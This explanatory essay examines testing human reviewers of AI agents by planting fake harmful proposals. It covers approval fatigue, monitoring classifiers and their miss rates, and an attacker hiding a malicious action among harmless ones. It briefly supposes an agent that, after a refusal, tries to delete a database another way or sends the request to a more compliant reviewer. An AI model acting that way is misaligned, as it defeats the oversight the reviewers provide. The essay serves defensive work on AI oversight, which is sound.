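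Approval fatigue also has a counterpart in email, where people get used to clicking on links from genuine colleagues. Reviewers probably form the habit faster, because an agent may ask for approval dozens of times in one session.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how this habit could affect safety. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests. With each further request, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. An automatic guard decides which actions to send to the reviewer and which to allow.

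For a reviewer who could handle 25 requests before tiring, sending every action for approval let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced that to 42%. The guard wrongly allowed some dangerous actions, but the less tired reviewer caught enough others to more than make up for them. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the guard sent most routine actions for approval, 50 harmless ones were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time.

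Turan acknowledges that these results follow from an assumed fatigue curve. Nobody had measured a real one. Figures that Anthropic published two months later suggest the curve was too optimistic. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, below the 20% that Turan assumed for a completely exhausted reviewer.

Another similarity with phishing tests is that the results depend on how hard the fakes are to spot. In the browser game, players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of those that went beyond the task, for example by reading stored passwords. They missed 52.5% of the commands that hid something harmful behind a familiar script name, compared with 28.4% of other attempts to leak data or run malicious code. A company could therefore lower its miss rate just by planting proposals that are easier to spot, much as it could improve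 its phishing figures by sending more obvious emails.

Difficulty matters less if the reviewer approves everything without reading, because they will miss crude and subtle proposals alike. Comparing how often a reviewer catches each kind could therefore help show what to change. A reviewer who catches crude proposals but misses subtle ones needs better information, while one who misses both may need fewer requests to review.

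But choosing a fair fake is harder for an approval queue than for an inbox. A phishing email is fraudulent no matter how convincing it is, but whether an agent may install a new package or rewrite a settings file depends on the company's rules and the task. Turan had three AI personas, standing in for human reviewers, label 125 actions. The cautious one considered 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. If a company plants the kind of action the personas disagreed about, a reviewer who approves it may simply tolerate more risk than whoever wrote the test.

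### Where it breaks down

A full-time reviewer is employed to catch harmful actions, so a planted proposal tests their main work, whereas a phishing email doesn't test a nurse's. Anthropic's study is also limited as evidence about full-time reviewers, because its testers had come to write code and the approvals interrupted them. Someone hired and trained to review might do much better, or might do worse after several hours of nothing but approvals.

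Simulated phishing emails and planted approval requests imitate different threats. A real phishing email often pretends to come from the personnel department or a colleague, but it comes from an outsider, and the recipient can look for signs of that, such as a strange sender's address. A real harmful request would come from the company's own agent, through the same window as every harmless one, so the reviewer has to judge the action itself.

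Planted proposals may therefore give reviewers false beliefs about a tool they use every day. Suppose an agent appears to propose deleting the live database three times in a month, but the security team planted all three proposals. Until someone tells the reviewers, they will think the agent is much more dangerous than it is, and may restrict it or stop using it. Reviewers who know about the tests may instead refuse a real attempt to delete the database, assume it was another test and not tell anyone that the agent needs investigating.

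A planted proposal also interrupts work more than a fake email, which an employee can simply delete, because the agent waits for an answer before its next step. In Anthropic's study, the dangerous text replaced the display of a genuine command, so a tester who correctly refused it also refused the command the agent had actually proposed. That hardly matters in an artificial project, but it could disrupt a real one.

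Another weakness of the miss rate is that a reviewer can get a perfect score by refusing every request. An employee could also pass a phishing test by leaving every email unread, but few people could do their jobs that way. Refusing an agent's request takes one keystroke, and a reviewer who expects trouble for approving a bad action has a reason to refuse them all.

In the browser game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five of the harmless commands. So about four in ten of the players who caught every threat also blocked many harmless commands.

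A company that tests reviewers with planted harmful requests has to count wrong refusals as well as misses. For example, two reviewers might each receive 1,000 harmless requests and a few planted ones. One refuses everything, which catches every planted request but also stops 1,000 useful actions. The other catches four out of five planted requests and wrongly refuses 20 harmless ones. The first has the better miss rate, but most companies would rather employ the second.

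### A closer precedent at the airport

Airports have tested people in this way for years. Security officers called screeners search X-ray images of passengers' bags for guns, bombs and knives, which they almost never find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag is safe, and the system then gives feedback.

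Showing baggage screeners fake weapons resembles planting proposals among approval prompts more closely than simulated phishing does. Looking for threats is the screener's job, every bag needs a decision, and the fake appears on the same screen as a real threat would. Screeners know about the system, which regulators in many countries require. When a screener spots a fake weapon, the system immediately shows that it was fake, so nobody has to search an innocent passenger or keep wondering whether there was a bomb.

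Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that airports use the results to judge individual screeners. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who catch too few of the fakes must take extra training and pass a test before they can screen again. Inserting fakes automatically can produce plenty of data. At the European airport in their study, each fake weapon appeared about 376 times a year on average.

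Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the fakes, much better than the 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. This shows that people can do well at a dull checking task with rare threats. But screeners are trained and certified, and they do nothing else while they look for weapons. The fakes also make threats seem less rare. We can't tell from these figures how much each of these differences contributes to the higher rate.

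The 88% probably overstates how well screeners would do against a real attacker, because some fakes are easy to recognise. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and the ratings suggested that 34% of the airport's fakes were unrealistic. Sometimes the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay where no terrorist would put it, such as on top of a small purse. Only 8% of the fakes inside bags looked unrealistic, compared with 65% of those among loose items in a tray.

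Screeners might then learn to spot badly inserted images instead of weapons. A planted proposal could have the same flaw if an agent that had been changing the colour of a button suddenly asked to delete the customer database. Real agents sometimes make bizarre requests, so the mismatch wouldn't prove the request was fake, but reviewers might come to rely on it to spot tests.

Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on the fakes also do better on a certification test. They argue that the system also improves detection, but their study measured how realistic the images were, not whether screeners caught more real weapons. That would be very hard to measure at an airport because real weapons are so rare. The evidence that planting threats helps comes mainly from laboratory studies.

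### Why rare threats are easy to miss

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Real threats are even rarer in baggage screening, where they make up well below 1% of cases, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

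Part of the explanation is that people become more inclined to answer "nothing there". *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that when targets are rare, people give that answer faster and after looking at fewer objects. They miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. A reviewer who has seen only harmless commands for months might similarly read less and approve sooner.

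The effect is hard to get rid of. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped people find rare targets was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. This also led to more false alarms.

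Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested something closer to the airport system by asking students to look for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. In one part of the experiment, 25 of 250 displays contained a T. In another, the students saw the same mix plus 50 extra displays followed by feedback. For 50 students, the extra displays all contained a T and were scattered at random among the others. For the remaining 52, the extra displays came in a single block halfway through, and half of them contained a T. Both arrangements helped students find more of the real targets, by about the same amount, without noticeably more false alarms.

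The phishing trials left open whether fakes by themselves keep people alert. Becker and colleagues provide evidence on this by comparing the same people with and without planted targets, and the planted targets helped. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

The benefit was modest and depended on which targets the researchers planted. In a version with eye tracking, 32 students found 75.6% of the real targets when planted ones were present and 68.0% when they were not. In another version, students searched for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were Ts, the students got better at finding real Ts but not real Os.

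The eye tracking suggests why. The students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers had planted most often, but they did not look at more of the display before giving up. If approval queues work the same way, a company that plants only requests to delete databases may make its reviewers better at catching deletions but not at catching requests that leak passwords.

There are several reasons not to expect the same improvement in an approval queue. When the researchers scattered the extra displays in the first experiment, they planted two targets for every real one, which raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. No company could make a quarter of its agents' requests fake without wasting a great deal of its reviewers' time. The students also only had to spot a T, which counts as a target wherever it appears. Reviewers have to understand what a command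 will do in context, because deleting a database may be right on a test server and disastrous on a live one. Finally, the students had no other task to finish.

A good score on planted threats may also be weak evidence that people would stop a determined attacker. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners at work, whereas screeners at the European airport caught 88% of fakes. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't contradict each other, but they are a reason to be cautious about good scores on fakes.

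The money spent on planting threats could also go to other safeguards. In breast-cancer screening, where tumours are also rare, one alternative is to have two people read each scan. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting scans with known answers did not improve cancer detection over this double reading. A company worried about inattentive reviewers could likewise add a second check, by a person or a machine. In Anthropic's study, the automatic check stopped 800 dangerous commands that a person had already approved.

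## How should planted proposals be run, if they are run at all?

Suppose the online shop whose agent maintains its website now employs 12 full-time reviewers. Each handles 150 requests a day for 20 working days a month, for a total of 36,000 requests. If the security team makes one in every 600 of these a fake, there will be 60 planted proposals a month, or five per reviewer.

### What 60 fakes can measure

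If the reviewers approve 12 of the 60 fakes, the team's miss rate is 20%. Another 60 fakes would probably give a different figure, so the shop should report a range. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate one from a small sample. For a miss rate p measured on n fakes, its limits are:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.2 and n = 60, the formula gives 0.218 ± 0.100, so the team's underlying miss rate is probably between 12% and 32%.

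The shop can therefore be fairly confident that its reviewers miss more than a tenth of such requests, but it should be cautious about announcing a trend. A drop from 12 missed fakes to seven the next month could easily be luck, though a drop to four would be harder to dismiss as luck.

The formula also assumes that the 60 results are independent. They might not be if the security team gave all 12 reviewers the same five fake proposals, because one reviewer could warn the rest. With the same five for everyone, the shop would also learn little about how the reviewers handle other kinds of harmful request.

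For one reviewer who misses one fake out of five, the same formula gives a range of 4% to 62%. That covers both an excellent reviewer and one who misses more than half of all harmful requests. Even if all 12 reviewers had exactly the same 20% chance of missing each fake, their scores would differ a lot:

| Fakes missed, out of five | Expected number of reviewers |
|---|---|
| None | 3.9 |
| One | 4.9 |
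| Two | 2.5 |
| Three or more | 0.7 |

A manager who saw these scores might praise four people for a perfect month and worry about roughly three others, when only luck separated them. There is about an even chance that at least one of the 12 would miss three or more.

After a year, each reviewer would have received 60 fakes, and an individual's range would be as narrow as the team's is after a month. But the agent, the workload and the reviewer may all have changed by then.

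The shop can reasonably report the team's miss rate, with its range, to managers and staff. It should tell each reviewer privately which fakes they missed, but not give a percentage based on five results. It should not rank reviewers or give managers individual miss rates based on a month of tests.

### When almost every alarm is a test

Suppose that one real request in 10,000 is harmful. The reviewers would then see about 3.6 real harmful requests a month alongside the 60 fakes, so about 94% of the harmful requests they saw would be tests. Nobody knows the real rate at this shop, and the share depends heavily on it:

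| Real requests that are harmful | Expected per month | Share of harmful requests that are tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 36 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 | 94% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.36 | 99.4% |

Planting fewer fakes would lower the share of harmful requests that are tests, but it would make the measurement nearly useless. With six fakes a month, the share would still be 63% at the middle rate, and the shop would have only six results for the whole team.

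A reviewer who assumes that a request to delete the live database is a test by the security team will therefore usually be right, and may refuse it without telling anyone. If the request was real, the agent is still running and may try to delete the database another way, or send the request to a colleague who approves it. A reviewer who is sure the request is a test might even approve it to save time.

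Reviewers should be required to respond to a suspicious request in the same way whether or not they think it is a test. The reviewer refuses the request and presses a report button, which pauses the agent. The system then checks the request's unique number against a restricted list of fakes. If the number is on the list, the reviewer learns that the request was a test and the agent resumes. If it isn't, security staff investigate.

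The check must use the number, not the wording, because the agent might really propose the same deletion that the security team planted last week. No request should be labelled as a test before the reviewer has decided on it, because an attacker who could influence the agent's messages could add the same label to a real attack.

This procedure causes some delay. At a 20% miss rate, the reviewers would catch about 48 fakes and three real harmful requests a month, so the agent would pause about 51 times, nearly always because of a fake. Automatic checking would keep most pauses short. Nobody has tested whether reviewers would keep following the procedure after months in which almost every alarm was a fake.

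### A crime laboratory that tests its own analysts

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, has dealt with many of the same problems. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the laboratory mixes mock evidence with real evidence from the police. A quality division, separate from the sections that do the testing, prepares the samples and knows the right answers. Mock cases might involve blood with a known alcohol content, a bullet from a known gun or a crowbar with a volunteer's fingerprints.

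Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the division submitted 973 mock cases, and analysts completed 901 of them. They identified 51 as tests, and may have recognised others without reporting them. The centre encouraged reports with a bet. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, an article in the *Houston Law Review*, says that analysts got a $10 Starbucks card for a correct guess and owed the director a dollar for a wrong one.

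The centre counted all 901 completed cases as satisfactory, although some involved errors. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint processing, so the centre added another check to the process. In another, the analyst seemed to have found an unexpected drug, but the quality division had contaminated the sample while preparing it.

The programme shows that an organisation can run covert tests for years on staff who know such tests happen, and can learn from the results. It doesn't show that the tests made analysts more accurate, because the centre had no comparison group. The programme was also much more intensive than the shop's plan. The centre aimed for mock cases equal to 5% of its completed casework, which at the shop would mean 1,800 fakes a month.

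### Before the first test

Some of these recommendations rest on experiments or measurements, though mostly from outside approval queues. Others follow from the arithmetic or are guesses based on phishing.

| Recommendation | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Give the same response to tests and real threats | Inference |
| Give general notice, agreed with staff | Practice at the crime laboratory; survey evidence on consent to phishing tests |
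| Make sure fakes cannot run | Practice in Anthropic's study |
| Set the difficulty in advance | Measurements from phishing and the browser game |
| Include harmless controls | Evidence of over-refusal in the browser game; the remedy is inference |
| Tell the reviewer promptly | Practice in airport screening; inference for approval queues |
| Send lessons to everyone | Randomised phishing experiments with students |
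| Keep team records apart from appraisal | Arithmetic; inference from phishing about hidden mistakes |
| Mark fakes separately in logs | Practice at the crime laboratory |
| Set a stopping rule | Inference |

The organization should tell reviewers in advance that some proposals will be fake, roughly how often to expect them, who will see the results and how to challenge a result. It should agree these rules with staff or their representatives. The ethical reason for giving notice is that people can't agree to tests they have never heard of. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016), for example, said publicly that analysts in five sections would not know whether they were working on a real case or a test.

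The main objection to general notice is that reviewers may look for signs of a test instead of signs of harm. Hundl and colleagues say the centre's reward made analysts unusually aware of the programme, yet the analysts detected only about 6% of the completed tests. If the shop wants similar feedback, it should ask reviewers how they recognised a fake only after they have refused and reported it. A prize for guessing beforehand would encourage them to treat a real threat as a game.

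In Anthropic's study, testers saw a dangerous command in place of the real one, which kept the fake from running. If the shop did the same, a reviewer who approved the fake might unknowingly release the real command, which nobody had read. It would be safer to insert a separate request with no command attached. If the shop does replace a real request, it should hold that request back and show it to the reviewer afterwards.

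A planted proposal can also do damage even if it is never carried out. If the agent's history shows that a person approved deleting the database, the agent may later treat that as permission. Mitchell and colleagues warn that careless approvals can teach agents the wrong thing when developers use them for training. The security team should therefore keep planted proposals out of the agent's history and any training data.

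The crime laboratory takes similar precautions. It keeps mock DNA profiles out of the national database by first comparing each unknown profile with a list of staff and purchased samples. It uses only property and non-violent crimes for mock fingerprint cases, because its examiners search prints from those crimes only in the local database. The shop shouldn't plant a fake it can't isolate safely, even though isolation takes work and may make the fake easier to spot.

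Setting the difficulty in advance prevents the shop from lowering its miss rate by writing easier fakes. Two or three experienced people should judge each fake with plenty of time and all the relevant information, and the shop should discard any they disagree on. One person's answer key is not enough, since the majority verdict of Turan's three AI personas matched his labels for only 74% of the 125 actions.

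The security team could then plant 30 obvious and 30 subtle fakes each month, choosing randomly who gets which. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the policy research organisation GovAI, says that synthetic attacks need to resemble real ones for the results to be informative. One objection to planting fakes is that they go out of date as agents change, and that even experts may not foresee what a real attack would look like. When researchers mixed 21 mock firearms cases with 779 real ones at the Dutch police laboratory, examiners spotted three of the mock cases because each request included cartridges from more than one gun, which real requests rarely did.

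Harmless controls are planted requests that look alarming but that a reviewer should approve. For example, Turan's collection includes a command that deletes a folder of downloaded software packages, which the agent can easily download again. Controls show whether a reviewer refuses requests just because they look alarming. The shop knows in advance that refusing a control is wrong. It could also count refusals of real requests, but someone would first have to work out which ones were wrong.

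Sixty controls would double the share of fake requests to one in 300, and controls deceive people too. The shop could reduce this burden by checking a random sample of real refusals instead. It shouldn't apply the error rate on controls to ordinary requests, because a control is much more alarming than a request to read a log.

### After the reviewer decides

When a reviewer approves a fake deletion, the security team should tell them immediately that nothing was deleted. Otherwise the reviewer may realise their mistake and spend an hour trying to recover a database that is still intact. The team should also explain that the request came from the team and not the agent, so that the reviewer doesn't come to distrust the agent.

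Telling reviewers promptly that a proposal was fake has two drawbacks. First, they may describe it to colleagues, so the security team should not expect to reuse it soon. Second, approving a harmful request and seeing no damage might make reviewers bolder, a possibility that phishing researchers have raised but not properly tested. Stating plainly what the real command would have done might help prevent this. Fakes should also arrive at random times, because reviewers who expected one every four days would relax after each test.

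The lesson doesn't have to be immediate, and the phishing experiments with students suggest that it should go to everyone. The shop could send all 12 reviewers a short explanation at the end of the week, describing the planted request and how to recognise the danger. With so few reviewers, the shop should leave out how many people missed it.

One reason to keep results out of appraisals is that five tests are too few to support a judgement about anyone's pay. People who fear for their jobs may also hide real mistakes, though this is still mainly an inference from phishing. Mitchell and colleagues call this kind of monitoring workplace surveillance and warn that employers may reuse the data to evaluate performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reviewers under pressure to lower their miss rate would probably do so by refusing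 more proposals.

The objection to judging reviewers on a year's worth of records is that the shop would be slow to notice one who approves almost everything. The shop also can't do this if it deletes individual records after three months, so it has to choose before it starts. If the purpose is to improve the queue, it can delete names after three months and keep the team totals. If it may act on an individual's record, it must say so beforehand, and monitoring law may require more justification for keeping records longer.

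Fake requests need to be identifiable in audit logs because somebody may later use those logs to investigate an accident. Anyone who counted every harmful request in the shop's log as real would find about 64 a month, nearly 18 times the true number. But reviewers must not be able to see which requests are fake. At the crime laboratory, one fingerprint examiner recognised a test because the record of who had handled the evidence included the quality division. The shop should keep the list of fakes in a separate file that only a few people can open, linked to the main log by request number.

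Because planted requests are kept secret from other staff, one of the few people who can insert them could try to disguise a real attack. The organization can reduce this risk by having a second person approve each planted request and by ensuring that the software that plants them can't run commands.

The shop should also decide in advance when to stop. Suppose it considers a miss rate above 10% unacceptable and plants 60 fakes. If reviewers miss 11 or more, the whole Wilson interval is above 10%, and the shop should stop testing and fix the problem. If they miss none or one, the whole interval is below 10%, and the shop could also stop. Anything from two to ten misses is inconclusive and might justify another month. Each additional check raises the chance of a misleading result, so the shop should also set a maximum, such as three months.

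The tests should end immediately, whatever the miss rate, if, for example, a planted proposal actually runs a command, a reviewer dismisses a real threat as a test, or wrong refusals rise sharply. If the shop stops testing after a good result, vigilance may decline later. To check for this, the shop could repeat the measurement after a big change to the agent or the workload, which would involve much less deception than permanent testing.

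### When to change the queue

A miss rate of 20% doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong with the reviewers. If the misses are spread across the team roughly as chance would predict, the cause is more likely to be something the reviewers share, such as too many requests or too little information.

The shop can test whether workload matters by randomly placing half the fakes among the first 50 requests of a reviewer's day and half among the last 50. If reviewers missed three of the 30 early fakes and nine of the 30 late ones, that would suggest fatigue, though chance could explain it. The same pattern over two months would be much more convincing. Random placement would also avoid the selection problem in Anthropic's study.

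If workload is the problem, the shop should cap it, as Reid and colleagues recommend. The shop's full-time reviewers have about three minutes per request in an eight-hour day. Developers who spent only one hour a day on 150 approvals would have 24 seconds for each, and training them to be vigilant would not give them more time.

When most people miss the same fake, the approval screen may be at fault. In scalex.dev's browser game, players missed the command "npm run analyze" 64.7% of the time, more than any other threat. The command runs a script stored under the name "analyze", so it doesn't show what the script will do. The game's history log did reveal the danger, but a reviewer has to know to look there. Displaying the script beside the approve button would probably help more than telling people to concentrate.

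People may also review differently after long exposure to the same kind of work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews in which 400 people, who had each done at least ten, assessed code written by AI agents. It reports that approval rose with repetition. Reviewers may have grown careless or learned which agents to trust, or the agents may have improved. A planted proposal could help distinguish these explanations, because better agents would not make reviewers more likely to miss a fake.

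Mitchell and colleagues suggest that failing to catch a planted proposal could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. One miss is weak evidence that a person has stopped paying attention, but it may be enough for a ten-minute break, which is a minor step. Retraining takes longer and may feel like a punishment, so it needs stronger evidence.

Sometimes the evidence does point to an individual. If one reviewer missed 30 of 60 fakes over a year while colleagues with a similar workload and similar fakes missed 20%, luck would be very unlikely to explain the difference. The shop should then find out whether that person needs training, better tools or a different job.

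### Ways to learn the same thing openly

Announced drills would let reviewers practise refusing, reporting and stopping an agent, but they would be a poor measure of ordinary vigilance. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes how the US Centers for Disease Control compared announced and secret tests at clinical laboratories. Most laboratories scored perfectly on the announced tests, but the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on the secret ones.

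The laboratories had given the announced tests to their most experienced staff, repeated the analyses or sent samples elsewhere. A reviewer who gets a labelled request has fewer ways to get help, so the gap might be smaller, but the same problem would remain.

Another option is a separate test queue, in which reviewers spend an hour judging requests they know are invented. One session could give as many results per person as a year of planted proposals, without deceiving anyone or risking that someone mistakes a real threat for a test. It would measure whether people can recognise a harmful request when they are looking for one. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that such tests may inflate accuracy because they don't resemble routine work and people may behave differently when they know they are being tested.

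The separate queue is most useful alongside a little covert testing. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of harmful requests in the separate queue but only 80% of similar ones planted in their normal work. They then have most of the knowledge they need, and the shop should look at their workload. If they catch 80% in both, the shop should look at their training or the information they get.

Reid and colleagues also suggest an exercise with no fake proposals. The organisation picks some completed work and asks reviewers to reconstruct what the agents did, why, and where someone could have intervened. This would show whether reviewers understand the agents they are supposed to supervise, though not whether they were paying attention at the time.

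Testing only volunteers would respect people's choices better than testing the whole team, but it would measure the miss rate less precisely. If five of the 12 reviewers volunteered, they would receive 25 fakes a month between them, and a miss rate of 20% would have a range of 9% to 39%. The result would also apply only to the volunteers, who may be the most careful people on the team. Reviewers might still feel pressure to volunteer, especially if managers could see who had declined.

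### Asking people to approve less

The most radical alternative is to stop requiring human approval for most actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Microsoft's argument that only actions with a higher impact or an uncertain outcome should go to human reviewers.

 

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes that experienced users of Anthropic's agents approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agents more often, so they still supervise but choose when to step in.

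If a company doesn't reduce permission prompts, its users may do so themselves. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A sandbox, an isolated space where the agent can't reach anything valuable, is a safer way to cut prompts. But Anthropic's engineers call it high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

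The shop could shrink the queue much further by sending reviewers only the requests that an automatic check blocks. According to *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Anthropic reported that its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in real use. At that rate, the check would block about 144 of the shop's harmless requests a month. If it also caught 89% of the harmful ones, as in Anthropic's study with paid testers, it would block about three of the 3.6. Reviewers would then see fewer than 150 requests a month instead of 36,000, and about one in 46 would be harmful instead of one in 10,000.

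The danger is that nobody would read the harmful requests the classifier allowed. At the classifier's 11% miss rate in Anthropic's study, about 0.4 harmful requests a month would get through, compared with 0.7 if the shop's reviewers checked everything and missed 20%. But these figures combine rates from different tests, and the classifier's advantage could disappear if it did worse on the shop's own requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed significantly more than the 17% Anthropic had reported for real use, partly because it did not check file edits. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

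The leading AI companies already use this kind of filtering to monitor their own agents, though their staff usually review actions after they happen. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them. If Anthropic planted fakes among those 50 at the shop's rate of one in 600, its reviewers would see about one every 12 weeks. Measuring their vigilance would require a much higher rate. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of synthetic attacks that human reviewers escalate, counting only the attacks that reach them.

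It makes sense for the shop to shorten the queue before testing its reviewers. With fewer than 150 requests a month, two reviewers could read every one independently, and the shop could spend the rest of its reviewers' time checking a random sample of what the classifier had allowed. Sixty fakes would make up more than a quarter of the shorter queue, so if the shop still wanted to measure vigilance, it would have to plant only a few each month and wait longer for an answer.
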